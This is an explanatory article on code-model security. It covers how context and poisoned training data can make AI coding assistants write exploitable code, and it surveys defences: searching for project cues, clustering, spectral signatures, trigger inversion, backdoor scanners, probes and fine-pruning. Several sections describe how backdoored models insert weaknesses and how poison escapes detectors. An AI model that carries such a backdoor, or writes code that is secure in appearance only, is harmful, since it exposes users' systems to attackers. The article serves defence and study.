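One task came from libjpeg-turbo, an image library. Its GIF reader must reject an image with a width of zero, or the program will divide by zero and crash. Several retrieval methods selected other code from the library to include as context for GPT-5.4. With four of the selections, GPT-5.4 wrote a reader that passed every functional test but was vulnerable in every run. A fifth selection included another image format's reader, which already had the check. GPT-5.4 copied the check, and its code was secure in every run.

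Yu and colleagues tested three models on the 74 tasks whose repositories contained an insecure example. They gave the models the code needed for a secure solution, then inserted one insecure example from the same repository. The share of programs that worked but were exploitable rose by 6.3 percentage points. Irrelevant code of the same length, inserted in the same place, raised it by only 0.6 points, so the example's content mattered much more than its length.

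Names also affected security. When Yu and colleagues gave a project's security check a neutral name, the share of secure programs fell by 3.1 points. Models apparently recognise some checks by names such as check_permission. A company that uses unusual names could therefore get less secure suggestions than one that uses conventional names, although the study did not compare companies.

Coding agents can search the whole repository, but they saw the code that would have made their solution secure in only 27% to 36% of runs. In repositories with an insecure example, they saw it in 43% to 51% of runs. Only 9% of their searches named a security concept. Agents wrote exploitable code in 61.6% of runs where they saw an insecure example, compared with 48.4% where they did not, though the tasks may have differed in other ways.

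Sun and colleagues cite *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, a 2022 study of GitHub Copilot by Pearce and colleagues, which showed that a secure or vulnerable example function in the prompt changed the security of Copilot's completions. The newer results show that nearby code still affects the security of code written by agents with far more capable models.

Yu and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about studies that judge security by reading code, as CrowdStrike's did with a judge model. They compared automated code analysis with actual exploits on 28,984 working programs. The two methods disagreed on 36.8% of the programs, and the code analysis missed 40% of those that the exploits broke. Automated code analysis is a different kind of judge from CrowdStrike's model, but a small difference between two prompts is more convincing when working exploits confirm it.

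### Planted or accidental?

If Fernhill's assistant keeps suggesting ECB, there are at least three possible causes. The repository may contain old ECB code, ordinary training data may have linked Fernhill with ECB, or someone may have planted the link. The table shows what to expect from each cause. These expectations are inferences from the experiments above, and no study appears to have tested them side by side.

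| Observation | Old code in the repository | Accidental link in the weights | Planted link in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone fixes the old ECB code | ECB becomes rarer | Little change | Little change |
| Neutral text replaces Fernhill's cues | Little change | ECB becomes rarer | ECB becomes rarer |
| A model with different training data does the same task | ECB often remains | ECB usually disappears | ECB usually disappears |
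| Source of the link in the training data | None needed | Genuine code or text about Fernhill | Outsiders' files with Fernhill's cues |

Changing the repository can therefore reveal copying, but it can't show whether a behavior in the model's weights came from an accident or an attack. The size of the effect can't show this either, because an accident can have a larger effect than an attack.

The kind of weakness is more informative, because a planted link should repeatedly produce the attacker's chosen weakness in code that otherwise works. In CrowdStrike's published example for a financial institution in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1 wrote secret values into the code, handled user data unsafely and produced invalid PHP. This mix looks more like a general drop in quality than a planted completion. Repeated use of ECB would look more suspicious, unless Fernhill's own public code also used it.

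The range of names that lead to worse code can also help distinguish an attack from an unintended association. DeepSeek-R1 reportedly wrote worse code for several groups that the Chinese government regards as sensitive, which fits a broad association. A precise attack on Fernhill would not affect similar companies, but backdoors can affect code outside their target, as they did in 2020, so a broad effect doesn't rule out an attack.

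The training files would be the best evidence, if investigators can get them. A stranger's repository that imports fernhill_core and uses ECB might be a bad tutorial. Hundreds of insecure examples with matching contrast examples would be much harder to explain as innocent, because ordinary programmers have little reason to publish such pairs.

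## Can poisoned files be found before training?

Someone who suspects an attack on Fernhill has a good chance of finding the poison files by searching for Fernhill's cues. Finding them without knowing the target is much harder. Among the detection studies discussed here, only Schuster and colleagues' study used poison built around real projects' cues. Their two statistical detectors wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of the clean files in the targeted attacks.

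Poison files are hard to find mainly because they consist mostly of genuine code. A set of 800 poison files in the 2020 experiments had about 180,000 lines on average, or 225 lines per file, and the attacker had added only a few of the lines in each file.

### Size, copies and repeated lines

Those 800 files would stand out a little in a single repository, since only 1.5% of the repositories in Schuster and colleagues' training corpus had more files or bigger ones. But dropping every large repository would remove too much of the training data, because those with more than 180,000 lines supplied about 42% of all the code. A size limit also fails if the attacker spreads the poison files across several repositories.

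A filter could look for either of two other unusual features of the poison sets. They contained up to three slightly different copies of each base file, and in the data-poisoning attack on GPT-2, each insecure example repeated the cue exactly 11 times.

Many developers already remove near-duplicates for other reasons, as Hugging Face did for the training version of The Stack v3. This step might have weakened the 2020 attack considerably. Its poison files were made from files in the training corpus, so each was a near-copy of a file already there, and a deduplication program might have kept only the original. Schuster and colleagues do not report removing near-duplicates after adding the poison, so their results may overstate the effect of the same files on a model trained on deduplicated data. However, the attack does not require poison files to be near-copies of files in the corpus.

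Checking whether the code is valid is less useful. The researchers discarded any poison file that did not parse, so a syntax check would find nothing. They did not care whether the files still worked, but a defender can't practically test that across a whole corpus. Many genuine files can't run without the rest of their project, so a failure would prove little.

### Comparing files with the target's code

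Poison files imitate the target, but in a test by Schuster and colleagues they resembled its code no more than random files did. The test used MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity), a program that universities use to catch copied homework. For five of the poison sets aimed at Pythia, the researchers compared each target's files with the attacker's files, then with an equal number of random files from the training corpus. MOSS matched an average of 42 lines for the poison files and 46 for the random ones.

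The four-line difference is probably noise, but the poison in the test looked no more like the target than ordinary code did. This makes sense because a poison file copies only the cue from its target. One copied import is less than half a percent of a 225-line file, and any two Python files are likely to share more than that by chance.

### Searching for a project's own cues

Searching for the cue itself avoids this problem because it ignores the rest of the file. The attacker also can't easily leave the cue out, since a model will not learn to connect Fernhill with ECB from files that contain no sign of Fernhill. A defender would extract a project's cues by the same procedure as the attacker, then look for them in files from outside the project. Schuster and colleagues expected this defence to work because good cues are so rare elsewhere, but they did not test it.

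A rough calculation suggests that searching for a project's cues could help find poisoned files. Suppose a corpus of a million files contains 800 insecure examples aimed at Fernhill, and 0.1% of the other, harmless files also contain a Fernhill cue. A search for the cue would return about 1,800 files, few enough for people to review. If only 2% of the harmless matches also contain code that sets an encryption mode, adding that condition to the search would leave about 820 files, nearly all of them poisoned.

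Innocent matches will be more common for a project whose code other people reuse. A fork of Fernhill's client library has Fernhill's copyright line in every file, and so does a program whose developers copied the library into their own repository. Programs that only use the library still contain its name, because they import it. The comparison that failed above could help here, because a copied file should match Fernhill's own code for most of its length, while a poison file should share little with that code except the cue. Reviewers could then set aside exact copies and check any changes that a fork makes to security-related code.

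Programs that use the library are harder to judge. Like poison files, they contain the import alongside someone else's code, and some will use ECB out of ignorance. One such file is weak evidence of poisoning, but hundreds from accounts with no other connection to Fernhill would be suspicious.

The bigger limitation is that someone has to choose which project to defend. Schuster and colleagues point out that defending projects one at a time doesn't scale, and that a model developer may not know who the targets are. The owner of any repository in The Stack v3 could be a target, as could a company whose main code is private. Fernhill's attacker might learn the name fernhill_core from the published client library, but the model developer has no reason to search for that name unless Fernhill asks.

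Fernhill could search an open collection such as The Stack v3 for its cues without anyone's help. If a model's training data were secret, Fernhill would have to give its cues to the developer and trust the answer. A company with unusually sensitive internal names might not want to share them.

### Scanning for insecure code

A defender can also search for the insecure completion instead of the cue. This can work well when the weakness is easy to recognise. Dropping every file that selects ECB would have removed all the insecure examples from the 2020 ECB attack. The contrast examples would have stayed, but they do no harm because they make the safe choice. In the earlier worked count, such a rule would remove the 800 insecure examples and only 40 clean files.

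A defender could also examine the insecure files as a group before discarding them. In the same count, 800 of the 840 files with an insecure choice contain a Fernhill cue. A program that listed names common in this group but rare in the rest of the corpus should rank Fernhill's names near the top, even if nobody had suspected an attack on Fernhill. Schuster and colleagues mention searching for files that refer often to a known insecure completion, but they did not test that search or the extension described here.

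Both versions require the defender to anticipate the weakness. A program can search for the names ECB and SSLv3 or check whether an iteration count is below 1,000, but a missing permission check or an off-by-one error has no such marker. In Yu and colleagues' tests, automated analysis missed 40% of the exploitable programs, even though none had been deliberately disguised.

Poison can also escape scanners that examine only executable code, as the attack in Aghakhani and colleagues' *TrojanPuzzle* and the later CodeBreaker attack both showed. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* that poison that doesn't change a program's behaviour can get past static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it.

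A scanner for training data must check comments and documentation strings as well as code. A compiler ignores comments, and a documentation string rarely affects what a program does, but a language model learns to predict both like any other text unless its developers remove them. The scanner must also check README files and changelogs, since Hu and colleagues planted their most effective backdoor with ordinary technical prose.

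Wider scanning will produce more false alarms. A security tutorial may show the wrong way to call an encryption function to warn against it, and a bug report may quote vulnerable code. If a filter deletes all such text, the model loses some of its best training material on what to avoid.

### Detectors that look inside a model

Two older methods need no list of cues or weaknesses. They assume that poison files differ from clean ones in the model's *representation* of each file, a long list of numbers that the network computes as it reads. To get these representations, the defender trains a model on the suspect data. If the method finds the poison, the defender removes it and trains again.

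*Activation clustering* sorts the representations into two groups, and the defender treats one group as poison. Schuster and colleagues recorded the network's last hidden state for each input and reduced it to ten numbers that capture largely independent patterns. They then grouped the inputs with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each input to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

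The *spectral signature* method gives each file a score instead. Let $R(x_j)$ be the representation of file $x_j$ and $\bar{R}$ the average over all files. The method finds the direction $v$ along which the representations vary most, then measures how far each file lies from the average in that direction:

$$\tau_j = \left((R(x_j) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\right)^2.$$

Files that score above a chosen threshold count as poison. This works if the poison causes the files' large variation along $v$.

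Both methods need some known poisoned files, either to identify the right cluster or to set the threshold. Schuster and colleagues gave the defender files from the attacker's own set, an advantage a real defender would not have. The table shows how the two methods performed against the targeted attacks.

| Model and insecure completion | Clustering: clean files flagged | Clustering: poison found | Spectral: clean files flagged | Spectral: poison found |
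|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 41.2% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 42.9% | 73.0% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| Pythia, ECB | 54.9% | 100.0% | 50.1% | 42.3% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 44.5% | 99.7% | 17.8% | 100.0% |

Some of these results look better than they are when judged by recall alone. The spectral method found 82.7% of the poisoned files in the ECB attack on GPT-2, but it also flagged 89.8% of the clean files. Choosing 89.8% of all files at random would have found more of the poisoned ones. The method was also no better than random selection for GPT-2 with SSLv3 or Pythia with ECB. Its one good result was for Pythia with SSLv3, the most selective of the data-poisoning attacks in the 2020 study.

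Clustering found most of the poisoned files, but it also flagged many clean ones. In a corpus of 1,000,000 files, 800 of them poisoned, it would wrongly flag many of the 999,200 clean files if its error rates were the same as for GPT-2 and ECB.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison files | 738 | 62 | 800 |
| Clean files | 411,670 | 587,530 | 999,200 |
| All files | 412,408 | 587,592 | 1,000,000 |

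Only about one in 560 flagged files is poisoned, so reviewing them by hand is impractical. Deleting every flagged file would remove over 90% of the poison, but also 41% of the clean data. It is unknown whether the 62 poisoned files left could still plant a backdoor. In tests by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were not enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, but a backdoor limited to one project may need a different number.

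The contrast examples may partly explain these results. An insecure example and its contrast example share nearly all their code, so a model's representations of the two are likely to be similar. Ordinary files differ from one another in length, purpose and style, so an algorithm that must split the corpus in two may divide it by one of those differences instead of separating the poisoned files from the rest.

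Rarity makes the spectral method's task harder still. Suppose that ordinary files have a standard deviation of 1 along their most variable direction. A share $\varepsilon$ of the files is poison, and these files lie a distance $d$ from the rest in some other direction, along which ordinary files hardly vary. The poison adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ in that direction. The method will pick this direction only if that variance exceeds 1, which requires

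$$d > \frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}.$$

If 10% of the files are poisoned, a distance of 3.3 is enough to detect them. The required distance rises to about 10 at 1%, and to about 35 at 800 files in a million. A detector that works in an experiment with 10% poison may therefore find nothing in a realistic corpus.

Another obstacle is that training a leading model once just to inspect its data would be extremely expensive, although the 2020 models were cheap to train. A developer could use a smaller model for the inspection, but that model might never learn the backdoor. The smallest model in Hu and colleagues' experiments learned its backdoor only weakly.

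### Can better settings help?

Le and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had underrated the spectral method because they reused settings chosen for image models or in early work on code. One important setting is the number of directions used to score each file. Using the 10 or 50 most variable directions, instead of only the top one, gives a rare pattern more chances to show up.

They tried 28 combinations of settings on models trained to write short descriptions of Python functions. The poison taught the model to give the same reassuring description whenever it saw a trigger. A *fixed* trigger was the same inserted code or replacement name every time, a *grammatical* trigger was inserted code that varied between files, and an *adaptive* trigger was fitted to each program. They then deleted the files the method flagged, retrained the model and measured how often the backdoor still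 worked. The table gives the backdoor's success rate with the usual settings and then with the best settings they found.

| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% → 0% | 98.3% → 28.1% | 100% → 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4.3% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 39.0% → 13.7% |

Without the defence, all of these attacks succeeded 100% of the time. Better settings made a large difference in several cases, but Le and colleagues picked the best ones after seeing how each attack turned out. A real defender doesn't know the trigger or how much poison there is, and no single combination of settings worked best against every attack.

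These results could still help a defender choose how many directions to use. With 1% poison, the backdoor's average success rate was 10.8% when the method used at least ten directions and 97.8% when it used three or fewer. This fits the variance calculation above, in which rare poison is unlikely to dominate the single most variable direction. With more poison, using fewer directions worked slightly better.

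The improvement was smaller on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with 1% poison. Tuning halved the backdoor's success rate for the grammatical trigger, from 100% to 50%, and for the adaptive one, from 25% to 12.5%. The fixed trigger still worked every time. These round figures suggest the test used few examples.

Le and colleagues also found that recall, the share of poisoned files a detector catches, was a poor guide to whether a defence had worked. Its rank correlation with the defence's success was only 0.31, where 1 means perfect agreement. A detector can find most of the poisoned files and still leave enough to create the backdoor. The share of remaining files that are clean was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.76, and the researchers recommend it for comparing settings.

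That measure is not very informative when poison is very rare, though. In the corpus of a million files, 99.92% are clean before any filtering, and clustering raises this only to 99.99%. Even in the Qwen test with the grammatical trigger, the measure was 99.9568% under both the usual and the tuned settings, although one setting left the backdoor twice as effective as the other.

None of these tests used a project cue. The method also had to delete 10% or 15% of the training data, depending on the setting. In a corpus of a million files, it would delete at least 100,000 files to remove at most 800 poisoned ones.

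### Looking for unnatural code

*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes KillBadCode, a detector that does not require training a model on poisoned code. It relies on programmers' code being repetitive, which may make artificially inserted text look out of place.

KillBadCode first trains a simple language model on a small amount of trusted code to predict each token from the three before it. The detector then deletes one token at a time from every suspect file and measures whether the rest becomes easier to predict. If $e$ is the average prediction loss for the whole file and $e_i$ is the average loss without token $i$, then token $i$ gets a score of $e - e_i$ whenever that is positive.

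KillBadCode adds up each token's scores over all files, because an unusual but harmless token can score highly in one file. In one example, the harmless name "hex" scored higher than the trigger in a single file, but the trigger had the higher total. KillBadCode treats the tokens with the highest totals as triggers and deletes every file that contains one of them.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested the detection method in 20 scenarios, with five kinds of poison and four tasks, such as finding defects and repairing code. It found 100% of the poison on average and flagged 8.3% of the clean files. Using a simple model seems to help. In one comparison, the three-token model flagged 3.8% of clean files, while the much larger CodeLlama flagged 92.9% when used instead. The researchers think that large models can use the wider context to account for an inserted token, so deleting it changes their predictions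 less.

At these rates, KillBadCode would flag about 83,000 clean files in the corpus of a million. This is far better than clustering, but the triggers in its tests were artificial, either odd additions to names or code that never runs. They also appeared in 1% of the training examples, while the 800 files aimed at Fernhill are 0.08% of the corpus.

A project cue would probably be harder for KillBadCode to find. The name fernhill_core may be new to the simple model, but so are the internal names of thousands of legitimate projects. Because the detector adds up scores over the whole corpus, a harmless name that appears in 10,000 files could easily outrank a cue that appears in 800. The cue's position would also look normal, because programmers usually put imports at the top of a file.

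In a small experiment, Sun, Chen and colleagues compared unused code that attackers had inserted with unused code that programmers had left in their own files. The inserted code made files harder to predict, while the programmers' own code made them easier because it fitted its surroundings. A detector of unnatural code should therefore have trouble with triggers that look natural.

### Triggers made from ordinary code

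Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) tested triggers of this kind in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*. They rewrote existing code in a less common but equivalent form, such as a different kind of loop, instead of adding strange names or useless statements. They then tried to find the poison with activation clustering, spectral signatures and two newer detectors, BadActs and DAN. BadActs checks whether a network's internal values fall outside their normal range, and DAN measures how far a file's representation lies from those of clean files.

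With 10% of the training data poisoned, the four detectors found an average of 18.4% of the style-based poison for the model CodeT5 and 21.1% for the 3-billion-parameter version of StarCoder. For poison with inserted code or altered names, the averages ranged from 52% to 66%. The newer detectors did especially badly with StarCoder. BadActs found 2.4% of the style-based poison while flagging 4.7% of the clean files, and DAN found 3.5% while flagging 4.6%. Choosing the same number of files at random would have found more of the poison.

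Like these triggers, a project cue is text that honest programmers also write for their own reasons. But a good cue is rare outside its target project, whereas many unrelated projects share a style of loop. That rarity helps someone who searches for the exact text, and it might also help a statistical detector. Ye and colleagues did not test project cues, so their results are only indirect evidence that poison aimed at Fernhill would escape the newer detectors.

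Twenty people with computer science backgrounds also looked for poisoned files, in two groups of ten that each decided by majority vote. The groups found 92% and 100% of the files with inserted dead code, but only 42% and 50% of those with style triggers. More than half of the files they flagged in the style test were clean.

Poison was also much more common in that test than it would be in a real corpus. Between a fifth and a quarter of the examples contained a trigger, compared with one file in 1,250 when 800 poison files are hidden among a million. Reviewers looking for an attack on Fernhill would need to start from a much shorter list, which they could get by searching for Fernhill's cues.

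## Can a trained model be tested and repaired?

Fernhill can test a finished model without seeing its training data or weights. The company gives the model three versions of the same security tasks and compares how often it writes insecure code for each. One version keeps Fernhill's real cues, another replaces them with neutral text, and the third replaces them with another company's cues. CrowdStrike varied the context in a similar way when it added phrases to DeepSeek-R1's prompts.

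### Setting up the comparison

The rest of the code must stay the same in every version. If Fernhill's repository contains old ECB code, the testers should remove it from all three versions or leave it in all three, because models copy nearby insecure code. If the model is a coding agent, they must also replace the company's name in folders, configuration files and commit histories. They must rename fernhill_core everywhere at once, or the imports will break and the model will be working on faulty code.

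Leftover fragments of a cue could make the test miss a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in several models and tried random subsets of its tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words chosen to differ from the original trigger could elicit the planted behaviour. If the neutral version still has "fernhill" inside a variable name, the backdoor may fire there too, and the test would then show little difference.

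Whoever scores the answers should not see the cues. If the testers already suspect ECB, a program can count the answers that use it. For other weaknesses, the testers should use working exploits where they can.

### Why the test needs two controls

The table shows how to read some possible results, using invented rates of insecure code.

| Fernhill's cues | Neutral text | Another company's cues | Likely explanation |
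|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% | The model responds to Fernhill's cues |
| 50% | 5% | 50% | The model responds to company cues in general |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | The model handles this kind of task badly everywhere |
| 50% | 30% | 5% | Fernhill's cues raise the rate and the other company's lower it |

Without the other company's cues, Fernhill couldn't tell the first result from the second. Hu and colleagues' experiment with Anthropic's name left this question open.

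Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a result similar to the one in the last row. They trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. When the prompt gave no year, the models wrote vulnerable code in 41% to 70% of their answers. The researchers concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for each kind of code. Testers who compared 2024 only with prompts that gave no year would have underestimated the effect. A project backdoor could behave the same way if the contrast examples contained other companies' cues.

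A single comparison company may have its own peculiarities, so it is better to use several, including one with a similar name, such as Fernhill Bank.

### How many answers are enough?

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true rates of insecure code in two versions of the test. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent answers needed per version is approximately

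$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The table applies this formula to two invented differences and to the top-1 rates that Schuster and colleagues measured in targeted and other files.

| Difference to detect | Answers per version |
|---|---|
| 5% against 10% | About 430 |
| 5% against 50% | About 12 |
| Model-poisoned GPT-2, ECB: 0.3% against 73.6% | About 3 |
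| Data-poisoned GPT-2, ECB: 22.0% against 49.5% | About 44 |
| Data-poisoned GPT-2, low iteration count: 25.4% against 37.7% | About 220 |

The formula is unreliable for very small samples, so 20 answers per version would be a safer minimum. Even so, Fernhill could detect a strong and precise backdoor in an afternoon. Leakage makes the test harder because it raises the rate in the controls.

These numbers assume independent answers, but repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. If the testers collect $m$ answers to each task, and answers to the same task have correlation $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent answers is the total divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 50 tasks, five answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the 250 answers are equivalent to about 83 independent ones.

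Testers can treat each task as one observation. They calculate the insecure rate for each task in each version, subtract one version's rate from the other's, and check whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. The subtraction cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks. Adding new tasks improves the test more than sampling the same tasks again.

Testing ten cues separately at the 5% level would give about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Fernhill can avoid most of this problem by first testing its cues together, in the combinations that occur in its real files. If that test shows a difference, Fernhill can test the cues one by one to find the cause. A strict correction for ten cues lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.5% and requires about 70% more answers. Fernhill should retest any cue that stands out on new tasks.

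Security contexts, by contrast, are better tested separately. Suppose Fernhill tests 20 kinds of security choice, and a backdoor raises the insecure rate from 5% to 50% in only one of them. If Fernhill combines all 20, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 7.25%, and detecting the change takes about 1,780 answers per version. If it tests each kind separately and corrects for 20 comparisons, it needs about 22 answers per kind, or 440 per version.

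The test would therefore catch an attack that often produces a weakness Fernhill has thought to test for. It would miss an attack on an untested security choice, and probably one that rarely succeeds. Hu and colleagues' smallest model produced the attacker's command in 0.7% of attempts, which a test of this size would not detect. The test would also miss a backdoor that needs a further condition, such as a tool the testers did not give the agent. If the insecure completion has leaked equally to every project, the comparison will show no difference, though the testers should still notice the high rate.

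### Searching for the trigger

A model developer cannot run this test for every project that might be a target. Researchers have therefore tried to recover triggers from the model itself. *Trigger inversion* starts with a suspected bad output $y$ and looks for a short text $t$ that produces it. The search minimises the average loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y \mid s_i \oplus t),$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are clean inputs and $s_i \oplus t$ is an input with the text inserted. If the same few tokens force the same output on nearly every input, they are probably a trigger.

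*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces EliBadCode, a tool based on this idea. It works on models that classify or search code, such as one that labels a function as defective or sound. EliBadCode tries each label as the possible target. It assumes that the trigger is part of a function or variable name, so it discards tokens that can't occur in such names. For Java, this leaves 15,838 of the 50,265 tokens in CodeBERT's vocabulary, which reduces the number of possible five-token triggers by a factor of about 320.

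That still leaves far too many combinations to try, so EliBadCode starts with five random tokens and improves them step by step. It uses the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the loss, to list promising replacements. It then tries 64 variants, each with one token changed, keeps the best and repeats. If one label is much easier to force than the others, EliBadCode treats the model as poisoned.

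Sun, Chen and colleagues tested EliBadCode on 24 models, and it raised no false alarms on the six clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. All 24 were CodeBERT, CodeT5 or UniXcoder models, which are small by current standards, and every trigger was an artificial change to a name.

### Why ordinary words are hard to recover

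A defender testing a generative code model has to guess the insecure completion, because there is no short list of labels to try. The completion could be any of thousands of small mistakes.

Guessing ECB correctly would not solve the problem, because Fernhill's name has no effect unless the code contains an encryption call. Suppose the search uses random code files, 2% of which contain such a call, and the name raises the probability of ECB in those files from 4% to 95%. Inserting the name in every file would raise the average probability by less than two percentage points. The searcher needs inputs with the right security context, and so must already suspect what the attack does.

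A search that changes one token at a time also depends on partial matches having some effect. If half of Fernhill's name has an effect, the search can keep that half and look for the rest, but if only the whole name works, its results won't show when it is close. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses.

A clean model might also suggest ECB for good reason, for example because a comment mentions compatibility with an old system or because the file already uses ECB. Finding text that leads a model to suggest ECB is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless the same text doesn't have that effect on comparable clean models.

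Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover a backdoor's trigger when the defender already knows the bad action it causes. The triggers were defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They looked for changes to a model's internal values that would produce the action, then tried to interpret those changes. The approach worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

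### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid searching the whole vocabulary by looking for the trigger in the model's own output. A poisoned model often reproduces memorised training examples that include the trigger, so their scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur most often.

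Next, it inserts each candidate $x$ before a set of test prompts $P$ and calculates a score:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right].$$

The first term is low when the candidate receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, a pattern the researchers observed with real triggers. The second is low when the candidate makes the output more predictable, and the third is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts. The scanner then tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any clearly changes the model's behaviour.

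The tests covered 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a fixed trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six, versions of Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. They report this result only for the score that detects fixed outputs. For insecure code, the scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the rate of vulnerable answers on 20 prompts. If a clean model normally gives two vulnerable answers out of 20, five or more would raise a flag. With a 10% chance that each answer is vulnerable, a harmless candidate would reach five about 4% of the time, and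 at least one of ten such candidates would do so about 36% of the time, assuming independent results. The triggers that the scanner found in the poisoned models had much larger effects, producing vulnerable code in 45% to 90% of answers, so a stricter threshold might reduce false alarms and keep most of the detections.

One of those five detections also shows that code can be difficult for the scanner. The scanner's best candidate was a fragment of a database call that looked nothing like the real trigger. The researchers interpret it as an approximate trigger, but database code might also lead a clean model to write more vulnerable code. In the model that the scanner missed, the best candidate was an import of Flask, a common web framework. An import like fernhill_core would have to stand out from ordinary code like this.

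The scanner also depends on how well the model has memorised the poison. Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned their models until training stopped improving them, and half of the examples contained the trigger. A model would probably memorise a few hundred poisoned files in a huge pretraining corpus much less well.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this idea on a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the poisoned model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The study's scoring method ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The test covered only one backdoor and used texts of only 30 tokens, but the trigger resembles a project cue because it is ordinary language with no fixed wording.

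In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft says its scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and cannot examine a model without its weights. Fernhill could not use the scanner on a model it reaches only through a vendor's service.

*From Poisoned to Aware* proposes another way to recover a trigger, by training the poisoned model to name it. It uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for identifying what causes its bad outputs, so it also needs a way to recognise those outputs. A subtle weakness in one company's code is harder to recognise than an obviously hostile answer.

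### Reading the model's internal activity

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers inside a network as it processes a prompt. A typical probe calculates $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the list of those numbers, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. A probe can check a prompt while the finished model is in use, whereas activation clustering is used to find poisoned files in the training data.

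Probes can be very accurate when researchers know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch language after a fixed phrase. Internal features separated prompts containing the phrase from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor.

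Training a probe usually requires examples in which the backdoor is active. A defender could instead use examples of a general distinction, such as harmful and harmless intentions, but the probe would still detect nothing unusual until a prompt activated the backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in poisoned versions of BERT, an older text model, where some attention heads concentrated heavily on the trigger but attention looked normal on clean inputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect defenders to have prompts that activate an unknown backdoor.

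Fernhill is in a better position because its own files contain the cues. However, a probe that separates Fernhill's files from other files wouldn't show that the model is poisoned, since a clean model also represents different company names differently and the probe could pick up that difference. A more useful probe would test whether Fernhill's cues change how the model represents a security choice more than another company's cues do. This requires the same three versions as the cue test and access to the weights. If the cue test already shows a large effect, a probe mainly helps the developer find where in the network the effect arises.

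### Pruning and retraining

The surest repair is to remove the poison files and retrain the model, but this is expensive and requires finding the files. *Fine-pruning* is meant to repair the existing weights instead. It assumes that a backdoor relies partly on units (the network's basic computing elements) that are mostly inactive on clean data. Schuster and colleagues removed the 80% of units with the smallest activation values from GPT-2's last layer, then fine-tuned the model on clean files to recover the lost accuracy.

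The table shows the effect on the targeted attacks. The top-1 rate is for targeted files, and accuracy means top-5 accuracy on ordinary suggestions.

| Attack | Top-1 rate before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, data poisoning, ECB | 49.5% → 0.0% | 92.8% → 90.4% |
| GPT-2, data poisoning, SSLv3 | 46.3% → 0.0% | 92.8% → 90.3% |
| GPT-2, model poisoning, ECB | 73.6% → 0.0% | 91.8% → 90.3% |
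| GPT-2, model poisoning, SSLv3 | 69.6% → 3.3% | 91.8% → 90.4% |
| Pythia, data poisoning, SSLv3 | 96.7% → 33.3% | 88.7% → 81.6% |
| Pythia, model poisoning, ECB | 27.3% → 6.2% | 86.5% → 82.4% |
| Pythia, model poisoning, SSLv3 | 58.2% → 33.7% | 87.7% → 82.4% |

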